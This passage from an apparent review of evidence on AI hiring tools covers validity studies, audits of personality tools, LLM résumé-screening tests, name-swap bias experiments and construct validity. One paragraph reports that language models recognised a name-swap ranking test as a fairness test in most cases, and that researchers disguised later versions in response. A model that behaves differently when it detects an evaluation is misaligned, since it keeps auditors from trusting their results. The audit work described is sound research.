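Accuracy also depends on what the model predicts. The pymetrics classifier's accuracy could show only how well it distinguished a client's staff from random players. Suppose a warehouse has mostly hired its employees' friends, and 80% of its staff play video games at home, compared with 30% of the random players. A model that labels gamers as staff and everyone else as non-staff will be right about 80% of the staff and 70% of the random players, or 75% overall if the two groups are the same size. But its predictions will have zero correlation with performance if gamers and non-gamers pack boxes at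 the same speed.

The vendor could check whether the staff the model scores highest are also the best packers. It could also train the model on performance data from the start. In *Improving AI Hiring*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler trained an algorithm to predict the productivity of microfinance loan officers. They point out that employers often don't have enough data on their employees to do this.

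Other models predict a recruiter's or manager's decision. *Better Together* reports that adding an AI interview's ratings to the usual information about junior candidates raised a model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.79. AUC here is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen candidate who passed the final human interview above a randomly chosen one who failed it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The improvement is large, but it could have come from learning what the interviewers liked.

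### When the ratings are biased

Supervisors' ratings are a more direct measure of work, but supervisors can be unfair. Many validity studies also don't record what the supervisors rated, as Sackett and colleagues complain, so an "overall performance" score might cover output alone or include teamwork and conduct.

Suppose two groups of equal size perform equally well, but supervisors rate group B 0.2 standard deviations lower than group A for the same work. A vendor builds a tool that reproduces the ratings exactly, and the employer passes the top half of applicants. The cut-off is midway between the two groups' average ratings, which puts it 0.1 standard deviations below A's average and 0.1 above B's. The bell curve then gives

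group A passing: 54%

group B passing: 46%

impact ratio: 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85

The tool passes the four-fifths rule, although rating error causes the whole gap between the two groups. A significance test would detect the gap once about 300 people from each group had applied, but it couldn't identify the cause.

A validity study would make matters worse. It would find a correlation of 1 between the tool's scores and the ratings. If the employer became more selective and passed only the top tenth, the impact ratio would fall to about 0.70, and a rejected applicant might sue. The employer could then use the study as evidence that the tool is job-related.

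Objective records, such as boxes packed or goods sold, can help because they don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. But they can also be unfair, since a manager who gives some salespeople the best territories will affect their sales as well as their ratings.

### Differential prediction

Auditors sometimes look for bias by checking whether a score predicts the same performance in each group. They fit a line to each group's data:

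predicted performance = *a* + *b* × score

If *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, people with equal scores perform equally well on average, whichever group they belong to. If women with a score of 60 perform better on average than men with the same score, the test underpredicts women's performance, and an employer that uses one cut-off for everyone will reject some women who would have done better than some of the men it hires. Psychologists call this difference between groups differential prediction.

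The check needs an accurate measure of performance. In the example of the biased supervisors, the tool would pass because equal scores go with equal ratings in both groups, even though a person from group B actually performs 0.2 standard deviations better than a person from group A with the same score. If another vendor built a test that measured actual performance perfectly, the supervisors would rate members of group B lower than members of group A with the same score. An auditor would then wrongly conclude that the test overpredicts group B's performance and so favours that group.

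Judging performance by outcomes outside the company avoids the bias of a particular supervisor. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared interview scores with applicants' careers a year later and found no difference by gender or ethnicity in how well the scores predicted those careers. But the careers depended on other employers' decisions. If many employers underrate the same group, career outcomes are biased against that group, just as a supervisor's ratings can be.

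### Experiments with AI interviews

The largest experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report that the company randomly assigned about 67,000 eligible applications to an interview by a human recruiter, an interview by an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters but did not score anyone. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and the results of a language and reasoning test, then decided whether to offer a job.

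| Outcome, as a share of all applications | AI interview | Human interview |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also surprised the company's recruiters, 48% of whom had predicted lower retention after AI interviews, while only 13% had predicted higher retention. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, calls the experiment "unusually direct outcome evidence".

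The gain came from hiring more people. In each group, 82% of the applicants who started work were still there a month later. The abstract of a 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, reports "no decline in the productivity of hired workers". More hires of the same quality benefit an employer that constantly needs call-centre staff, but they don't show that the AI interview made recruiters better at telling strong applicants from weak ones.

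Jabarian and Henkel think the AI agent collected better information. It covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in 50% of interviews, compared with 25% for the recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because an applicant didn't meet a requirement. Another explanation is that recruiters became more generous. They gave AI-led interviews higher scores, mainly by giving fewer low scores and more medium ones. They judged these interviews from a recording and transcript, rather than conducting them themselves. The experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of the AI agent's questions.

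The company had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian became its unpaid chief AI economist after the study ended.

*Better Together* comes closer to testing whether AI improves selection. In its first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an interview with an AI system from the vendor micro1. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the AI's report and recruiters who saw only a résumé and a résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had picked them. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

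The difference is 17.5 percentage points, but with so few finalists the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 34. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications for a junior programming job, made the AI interview part of the normal application process. Finalists from that process passed 20 percentage points more often, with a plausible range of −3 to 43. Two of the paper's four authors work at micro1.

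Part of the advantage in the second experiment may come from differences between applicants who finished the AI interview and those who didn't. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and about 75% of applicants never completed it. Five months later, 23% of those who had passed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had failed and 16% of those who hadn't completed it. Finishing the interview may therefore have been a sign of how keenly someone was looking for work. The first experiment avoids this problem because everyone in it had finished the interview. Its result is good evidence that the report contained something hiring managers valued, but neither experiment measured how well the successful candidates did the job.

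### Experiments with automated screening

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) describes an experiment in Ghana that tested what happened when software alone screened applicants. A charity that places graduates as teachers in rural schools had 697 applicants write six short essays each. The researchers randomly assigned each application to a human grader, a human grader who could see GPT-4's grades, or GPT-4 alone. Applicants who scored at least 18 out of 30 could attend a day of interviews and teaching exercises, where the assessors didn't know who had graded the essays.

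Grading by GPT-4 alone raised the share of applicants who were eventually hired by about 11 percentage points, or 73%. Giving GPT-4's grades to human graders had no significant effect on hiring. When the human graders disagreed with GPT-4, they stuck with a grade different from GPT-4's more than 80% of the time.

GPT-4 also gave higher grades on average, and the pass mark was the same for everyone. If human graders invited half of the applicants and GPT-4 invited nearly all of them, offers could almost double without either being able to tell good applicants from bad. The charity leaves places empty when it can't find enough good candidates, so a more generous first stage can produce more teachers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the human graders were rejecting people who could pass the later tests, and weaker evidence that GPT-4 was better at ranking applicants. The model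 dates from 2023, so a current one might do better or worse.

Avery and colleagues avoided the pass-mark problem by comparing scores directly. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and recorded interviews with applicants. A widely used commercial AI tool and professional recruiters both scored 1,019 of the recordings. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score.

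Avery and colleagues write that the AI tool predicted success "substantially better" than the recruiters, which slightly overstates the evidence for this outcome. When they put both scores into one model, the difference between them was significant only at the 10% level, as it was for predicting whether unemployed applicants found work. The AI tool had a clearer advantage in predicting who held a senior job, but the researchers hadn't registered that outcome in advance, and some applicants may already have held senior jobs.

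The AI score had a correlation of about 0.14 with getting a new job, and the human score had one of about 0.08. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table of ordinary methods, because getting a job also depends on luck, location and how hard someone looks. Avery and colleagues also scored résumés with a commercial screening tool, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.08 with getting a new job among 2,437 applicants.

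The AI tool outperformed human recruiters even though its developer had trained it to imitate human experts. This may be because the training data covered more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, which would tend to average out individual quirks. For example, the recruiters in the study gave later answers scores that followed their score for the first answer very closely, and their scores became less predictive as the day went on.

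Studies of résumé screening are also encouraging. *Better Together* reports that in a 2020 study by Bo Cowgill, a machine-learning screener chose better candidates than human reviewers did and gave more interviews to people with unusual backgrounds. Awuah and colleagues add that the candidates it selected were generally more productive. Avery and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Li and others, which used past applications to simulate different résumé-screening algorithms. The algorithms would have picked candidates with greater hiring potential than the ones recruiters chose. The simulation has to estimate what would have happened to people nobody interviewed, so it is less direct evidence than an experiment.

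Better evidence on job performance may come from two projects registered in 2026. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026) describes a randomized trial of AI résumé screening that will examine the quality of the employees selected. In *Hiring on Soft Skills or Qualifications*, Garlick (2026) plans to follow up an earlier trial of a recommendation algorithm by measuring retention, performance and wages.

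### Prediction without a known trait

An employer can make good use of a score it can't explain. If the score predicts job performance, applicants chosen by it will, on average, do the job better than applicants chosen by lottery. Biodata questionnaires correlate with job performance at 0.38 because they are scored on which answers went with good work, even if nobody knows why those answers matter. The Uniform Guidelines accept evidence that a score predicts performance (criterion evidence) without evidence of what trait it measures (construct evidence).

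But the employer won't know when to stop trusting the score. Suppose a game predicts who will stay in a call-centre job for a month because people with few other offers happen to score well on it. The correlation could disappear when the local economy improves. The Ghanaian charity had a similar problem. It had treated a good essay as a sign of effort and motivation, but by 2023, according to Awuah and colleagues, about 60% of applicants had used a language model to write at least one of their essays. A score that rewarded polished writing might have predicted commitment the year before but predicted little afterwards.

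An employer also needs to know what trait a test measures to offer an equivalent test to applicants with disabilities. For example, a person whose disability affects how she plays a reaction game could reasonably ask to demonstrate the same ability in another way.

A score that predicts an outcome doesn't necessarily measure what the vendor says it measures. Avery and colleagues suggest that their AI tool "captures soft skills and potential that humans overlook". It might, but a simpler possibility is that it measures skill at interviews. Most of the applicants who found new jobs probably had to do well in an interview to get them, so a tool that measured only interview skill would predict who found a job. That tool might still be useless for predicting who writes better code.

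## Testing scores with altered inputs

An outsider with no data on job performance can still test a hiring algorithm by altering the applications it scores. The score should stay the same when the auditor changes something irrelevant to the job, such as a résumé's file format, and rise when the auditor adds a qualification the employer asked for. The auditor needs only access to the product and some applications to run through it. One such audit found that two personality tools often gave the same person very different scores. Researchers now run similar tests on language models that screen résumés.

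### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Humantic AI and Crystal sold software that predicted applicants' personalities from their résumés or LinkedIn profiles. An employer could describe an ideal candidate and rank applicants by how closely they matched. Both tools used DiSC, which scores people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. DiSC's website advised against using it to screen applicants. Humantic AI also scored the Big Five, a better-studied set of traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. Crystal advertised 80% accuracy and Humantic AI advertised 80% to 100%, but neither published its method in any detail.

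Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested both products between November 2020 and September 2021 for *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022). They recruited 94 graduate students in technical fields at New York University, who supplied 89 résumés, 92 LinkedIn addresses and 32 Twitter handles. The subscriptions cost about $3,000.

The researchers took no position on whether personality is real or matters at work. Building on the qualitative analysis by Sloane and colleagues, they tested three assumptions that the vendors made by selling scores for ranking people:

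- **File format doesn't matter.** Recruiters compare applicants who sent PDFs with applicants who sent other kinds of file.
- **A résumé and a LinkedIn profile are interchangeable.** Both products let employers rank people scored from one against people scored from the other.
- **Scores last.** Neither vendor told employers how long a score remained valid.

For each assumption, the team scored the students twice and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets of scores put the students in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A standard psychometrics textbook by Nunnally and Bernstein calls for a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for tests used to make decisions about individuals. Even at 0.90, if scores follow bell curves and an employer passes the top half, about 14% of those who pass would fail on a second scoring. At 0.23, about 43% would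 fail, close to the 50% expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23–0.53 | 0.09–0.39 |
| Same résumé, a month later | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.53–0.87 | 0.22–0.77 |

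Each range runs from the least to the most stable trait. Crystal's lowest figure for file format, 0.82, was for dominance. When Crystal read a PDF instead of plain text, two students' steadiness scores rose from about 30 to about 60, and two others' scores roughly halved. Crystal had scored the PDFs four months before the text files, but it gave identical results when the team resubmitted the text files a month later, so the delay probably didn't cause the differences.

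The 0.23 is the correlation between the dominance scores Crystal gave to students' résumés and to their LinkedIn profiles on the same day. The comparison included 86 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.42. A vendor could reasonably defend either score alone by arguing that a LinkedIn profile contains different information and should give a different result, but that argument would not justify putting résumé scores and LinkedIn scores on one ranked list.

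Humantic AI had trouble with links because it permanently connected an email address and a LinkedIn address whenever both appeared in the same document. When the researchers then submitted a page containing only the email address, the software returned the personality profile from LinkedIn. They also changed the score it produced from the LinkedIn profile by submitting a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". In one case, the software connected a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. To test the résumés themselves, the researchers first had to remove names and contact details.

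Adding a link also raised the group's median extraversion score from 4.1 to 6.4 out of 10 and lowered its median dominance score from 6.9 to 5.7. An employer looking for extraverts would therefore have favoured applicants who happened to include a link. The paper gives the delay between the two scorings as four months in one place and two weeks in another, but its log of dates supports two weeks. Humantic AI's scores for unchanged résumés were very stable over a month, so the delay can't explain much of the change.

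Some of the correlations might be higher in a broader sample. The computer and data science students in this one may resemble one another, and correlations fall when people differ little. At least half of the students scored 5 or below out of 100 on Crystal's dominance scale, so a small change in scores could reorder many of them. But employers often compare applicants with similar backgrounds, so a ranking tool has to work on such a group.

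Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined to stay independent, which meant giving up possible access to the model and its data. They couldn't rule out that the company changed its software in response. They tested the personality scores but not the "job fit" or "match" scores that employers could use for ranking, because they didn't know how employers defined an ideal candidate.

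Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could count as a valid personality assessment. Their conclusion applies to the versions sold in 2020 and 2021. They published their code, so a buyer could repeat the test on a current version for the price of a subscription.

### How unreliability limits prediction

An unreliable score can't predict job performance well, even if the trait behind it matters a great deal. In classical test theory, a score is the sum of a person's true level and random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people. Error makes the scores more spread out without making them any more closely related to performance. The correlation therefore shrinks:

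observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the performance measure)

Suppose the employer measures performance perfectly. A trait's true correlation with performance can't be higher than 1, so a score's observed correlation with performance can't be higher than the square root of its reliability. If Crystal's dominance score has a reliability of 0.23, the limit is √0.23, or about 0.48. No real trait predicts performance perfectly, and with a more realistic true correlation of 0.20, the observed correlation would be 0.20 × 0.48, or about 0.10.

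| Reliability of the score | Highest possible correlation | A true correlation of 0.30 becomes | A true correlation of 0.20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

HireVue reported a reliability of 0.72 for candidates who took its interview twice. That level of reliability lowers the correlation between scores and job performance by about 15%, which is tolerable. A reliability of 0.23 lowers it by more than half. An employer that hired the top-scoring tenth would then get people who perform 0.17 standard deviations above the average applicant, instead of the 0.35 it would get with perfectly reliable scores.

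Supervisors' ratings are unreliable too, so the real correlation would be lower still. The standard correction for unreliable ratings, which raised 0.23 to 0.30 in the figures for ordinary hiring methods, uses the same formula in reverse. Correcting for unreliable ratings is reasonable when the aim is to find out how well a test predicts actual performance. But a vendor shouldn't correct for the unreliability of its own score, because the employer has to use the score as it is.

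The limit of 0.48 assumes that the résumé score and the LinkedIn score measure the same trait equally well, which may not be true for Crystal. If the résumé score were accurate and the LinkedIn score nearly worthless, they would also correlate weakly, but the résumé score's limit would be higher. The error also might not be random. The résumé score could predict performance by picking up something that LinkedIn profiles lack, such as careful proofreading, though an employer would have no reason to call that dominance.

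Scores that are stable over time can still differ between input sources. Humantic AI's scores from Twitter accounts were exactly the same seven to nine months later, but for the 18 students with both Twitter and LinkedIn scores, the two sets had almost no positive relationship.

### Speaking German in a test of English

Some tools fail because their scores don't change enough. In 2021, Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who also worked on the personality audit, took Curious Thing's automated phone interview. Gizmodo Australia reports that she scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency when she answered in English. She then took it again, reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9 for English. She scored 6 again in a third interview, also in German. MyInterview, a different product, gave her German interview 73%.

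Schellmann wondered how such tools treat people with accents or speech disabilities. In Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI*, she says vendors told her employers would get an error message if the software couldn't make out what a candidate was saying. The employer could then offer a human interview instead.

An English test that awards two-thirds of the marks to someone speaking no English has a serious fault. One person's interviews are enough to show that fault, but not how often the software misjudges English. The score did fall by 2.5 points, so the language had some effect. The tool also gave a score of 6 twice, so a retest alone would have made it look reliable.

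### Résumé pairs with a known better candidate

To test whether a language model recognises the better résumé, an auditor must know which one is better, and recruiters' opinions are a poor guide. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoid this problem by creating résumés that are better or worse by design. They collected 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology and sales jobs, and split each into required and preferred qualifications. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. Weaker versions lacked one, two or three of these, while stronger versions added up to three preferred qualifications.

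The rule for ranking a pair is simple. Let *A* and *B* be the sets of relevant qualifications that two candidates have. If *A* contains everything in *B* and at least one thing more, a valid screener must choose the first candidate. If the sets are identical, it should decline to choose. The researchers told each model that it could abstain and calculated two scores:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model chose the stronger candidate / all unequal pairs

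discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model abstained / all equal pairs

The first term is misleading because this study has no data on job outcomes. It measures whether a model follows the job description. If the description asks for ten years of experience, a model can get a perfect score by favouring applicants who have it, even though experience barely predicts job performance.

The table gives the share of unequal pairs in which each model chose correctly. Each share is an average over two sets of résumés, one written by Gemini and one by Claude, and the models generally did a little worse on Claude's. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

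| Model | One qualification differs | Two differ | Three differ | Abstained between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
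| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing correctly in 96% of pairs overall. Most of its mistakes were abstentions, as they were for every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the weaker candidate in only about 0.3% of pairs, which might satisfy an employer that sends undecided cases to a recruiter.

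Both formulas are needed. Llama 3.3 70B did very well at abstaining when candidates were equally qualified, but it also abstained in about half the pairs where one candidate had an extra qualification. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always picked someone, so it was usually wrong when the candidates were equally qualified.

The results also depended on how the prompt was worded. When a person reworded it without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B's share of correct choices fell from 0.96 to 0.69 for software jobs, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. An audit of a language model therefore needs to use the employer's own prompt.

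The models did worse on real résumés. When the researchers altered the qualifications on software engineers' résumés from Reddit in the same way, the models chose correctly nine percentage points less often on average. GPT-5's rate of correct choices fell from 94% to 87%.

Some of the "errors" look like sensible decisions. In one example from the paper, a résumé lists a computer science degree from Harvard and the paired résumé lists no education. Seven of eight models abstained, which counts as a mistake. But the job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so the candidate without a degree might also have qualified. In another example, the stronger candidate's only advantage is a sentence about "technical curiosity" and a passion for industry trends. Six of nine models abstained, and a good recruiter might have done the same.

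The design also leaves out the comparisons recruiters find hardest. If one applicant knows Python and another has managed a team, neither has everything the other has, so the rule doesn't determine which is better qualified. A high score is evidence that the model can check a résumé against a list of requirements, but a low score is more informative because a model that can't do this shouldn't screen anyone.

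Castleman and colleagues also gave equally qualified candidates names, awards or memberships that suggested their race and sex. When the models had to choose a candidate, White men generally had the lowest selection rates, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The gaps were smaller or reversed for a German-speaking sales job. When the models could abstain, which race they favored for wind turbine technician jobs depended on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the Black candidate in 39% of pairs and the White candidate in 28%, while Llama 3.1 8B picked the Black candidate in 36% and the White candidate in 41%.

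The paper also reports that White applicants did better than Black applicants for software engineering jobs when models could abstain. But its race figures for those jobs are identical to its gender figures, probably because of a copying error, so the claim is unreliable.

The awards are also a problem because a White man's résumé might list one from the "European Men's Professional Association", which looks stranger on a résumé than one from an association of Black professionals. With awards and memberships, models wrongly preferred White men in 14% of equal pairs, compared with about 24% for the other groups. With names alone, the rate was between 10% and 12% for all four groups. Some of the gap may be due to the odd organization rather than to the candidates being White men.

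### The same qualifications in different words

Applicants with the same experience may write very different résumés. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each one's résumé. One was a plain list of bullet points. The other four added padding, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI tool would, or imitated the messy text that software can produce when it extracts text from a file. A program checked that all five versions gave the same facts.

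Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the candidates' scores in pairs. Changing the presentation altered the result in 28% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate at identifying the stronger candidate, with 78% correct, but its result still changed in 30% of comparisons.

The figures include cases where a tie became a preference or a preference became a tie. A fifth of the original pairs were candidates of equal standing, and ties between such candidates are easily broken. The models date from around 2024 and have at most eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the models that large vendors can afford. They are more relevant to a small firm running a free model on its own computers.

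Two simple keyword-matching programs changed their results in only 4% to 5% of comparisons, but they picked the stronger candidate less than half the time. Their results were stable partly because the test's different versions of each résumé kept many of the same key phrases.

### Swapping names

In a name-swap test, the auditor submits the same application under names that suggest different races or sexes. Economists have used this method on human employers for decades. An experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies found that, within the same employer, applications with White-sounding names got a reply about 1.6 percentage points more often.

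*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the design with 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The applications in each pair differed only in the candidate's name.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured White names by 2.12 points. No later model significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points.

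Gao and colleagues suggest that developers reversed the bias through later training of the models. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024. The evidence that newer models rarely favour White or male names is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of the change.

The average gap can also hide a good deal of inconsistency. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White name got a "yes", and *c* the number in which only the Black name did. The gap is (*b* − *c*) divided by the number of pairs, and the usual significance test, McNemar's, is

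χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Only the White name passed (*b*) | Only the Black name passed (*c*) | Gap in percentage points | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 mini treats the two groups alike by this test, but it gave different answers to 1,775 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. That is 7.4% of pairs, more than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These differences nearly cancel out between groups, but an individual applicant can still lose an interview because of her name. Some of the differences may be random, because a model can give two answers to the same question even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Submitting each application twice under the same name would show how much of the difference is random.

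A candidate's name may also affect the résumé summary a recruiter reads. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under different names. The facts stayed much the same, but the evaluative language varied with the name, mostly at the extremes and especially in open models. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions were unstable, shifting in both directions, so an audit of average gaps could miss the effect.

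*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) covers the newest models in these studies. It used about 40,000 requests to test Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. After a correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a significant difference. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, with a plausible range of less than a point.

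A model can easily recognise a ranking test as a test. When researchers showed models the same application under four names, the models tied all four every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties between names don't show that they were hiding a prejudice. Four identical applications deserve a tie, so this version of the test reveals almost nothing.

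Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications. Across many sets, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models rarely identified this version as a test, and their rankings still showed no significant racial gap. The first applicant on the list gained about a tenth of a place, an advantage at least as large as any the researchers found for race or sex. An employer could reduce this advantage by running the list several times in shuffled order.

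The researchers also checked whether their method could detect a bias if one existed. They altered some triage rankings to put one group at a disadvantage, then used the method to estimate how large that disadvantage was. It worked well for large gaps but not reliably for the smallest ones. Auditors who find no bias should always report such a check, because without it readers can't tell whether the model is fair or the test was too weak to detect a bias.

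All of this evidence comes from general-purpose models with simple prompts, and a vendor's product may add its own prompts, training and filters. A name is also only one clue to a person's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites earlier work in which models inferred applicants' ethnicity from anonymized résumés through subtler cultural markers. An employer that hides names may therefore remove less information than it expects, and a name-swap test won't detect a model that reacts to these other clues.

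### Models that prefer machine-written text

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tests whether a language model favors résumés it has partly written. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models became common. Various models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

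After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the writing, the researchers found a "self-preference" of 67% to 82% in the larger models. This is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one. GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it chooses its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

The models may favour their own summaries partly because those summaries are better written. To test this, the researchers asked 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs without knowing who had written what. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured their own summaries even where people preferred the human version. The sample was small, with three people judging each set of 30 pairs, but the result makes writing quality a less convincing explanation.

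"Self-preference" may be the wrong name, though, because GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference for its own over other models'. Much of the effect could be a preference for the polished style that these models share. In that case, almost any good model would help an applicant, whichever one the employer uses.

The models received only the two summaries, with no job description, so the test exaggerates how much a summary would count in a real application. In a simulation somewhat closer to real hiring, a model chose four finalists from ten résumés for each of 24 occupations. Five résumés had summaries written by people, and five had summaries written by the model itself. Those with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. All the models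 date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the preference from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote worked better, lowering GPT-4o's preference to 30%.

The majority vote is less impressive than it sounds. If GPT-4o picks its own summary 91% of the time and the other two voters toss coins, the majority picks it about 70% of the time:

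0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 ≈ 0.70

The preference falls from 82% to about 41% because two of the three voters are guessing. The small models in the study, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, were not necessarily guessing, but they are weak, and the study reports only how much the preference fell. Before adopting such a panel, an employer could test it on pairs of résumés where one candidate is known to be better, to see whether it still picks that candidate.

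## Testing whether a tool measures the trait it names

Employers often buy a hiring test because of the trait in its name, such as "conscientiousness" or "problem solving". To check whether the test measures that trait, an auditor looks for evidence of what psychologists call construct validity by comparing the scores with other measures of the same trait and with measures of different traits. Studies of video interviews show that software can copy human raters' impressions fairly well. But the software's scores usually agree only weakly with applicants' descriptions of themselves, and its scores for supposedly different traits correlate substantially with one another.

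### The Jacobs and Wallach framework

A vendor has to infer conscientiousness from something a computer can record, such as words or mouse clicks. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call the assumptions behind such an inference a measurement model. A very simple one looks like this:

score = *a* × named trait + *b* × other traits + error

Reliability depends on the size of the error, so if the error is small, people will get the same score twice even if *a* is close to zero. Construct validity depends on how large *a* is compared with *b*.

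Jacobs and Wallach drew on psychology, education and political science to describe seven kinds of evidence for whether a tool measures the trait it names. They wrote mainly about teacher ratings, criminal risk scores and health care, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their list to language models used as judges. The list also suits hiring, for example when a vendor scores applicants' conscientiousness from a recorded interview.

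An auditor can start by checking who scores high and low. If a notoriously careless employee gets the top score, something is probably wrong. Jacobs and Wallach call the plausibility of the scores face validity. It is subjective, and they consider it necessary but not sufficient.

Content validity is how fully the measurement covers the concept. (In the Uniform Guidelines, the term means that a test samples the actual work.) A vendor measuring conscientiousness has to define it, since it could mean keeping promises or keeping a tidy desk. The vendor also has to choose relevant inputs. Jacobs and Wallach describe health-care software that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients often had less access to care, so their costs were lower for the same needs, and the software underestimated how much help they required. A hiring model that treats long answers as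 a sign of diligence could make a similar mistake with applicants who find speaking difficult. Finally, the vendor has to combine the inputs sensibly. A longer answer may show more care up to a point, but a model that raises the score for every extra word will favour people who ramble.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same trait, such as a questionnaire or ratings by former colleagues. Those measures have to be sound themselves, because two video tools trained on the same recruiters' ratings would agree with each other even if the recruiters had been judging charm instead of the trait.

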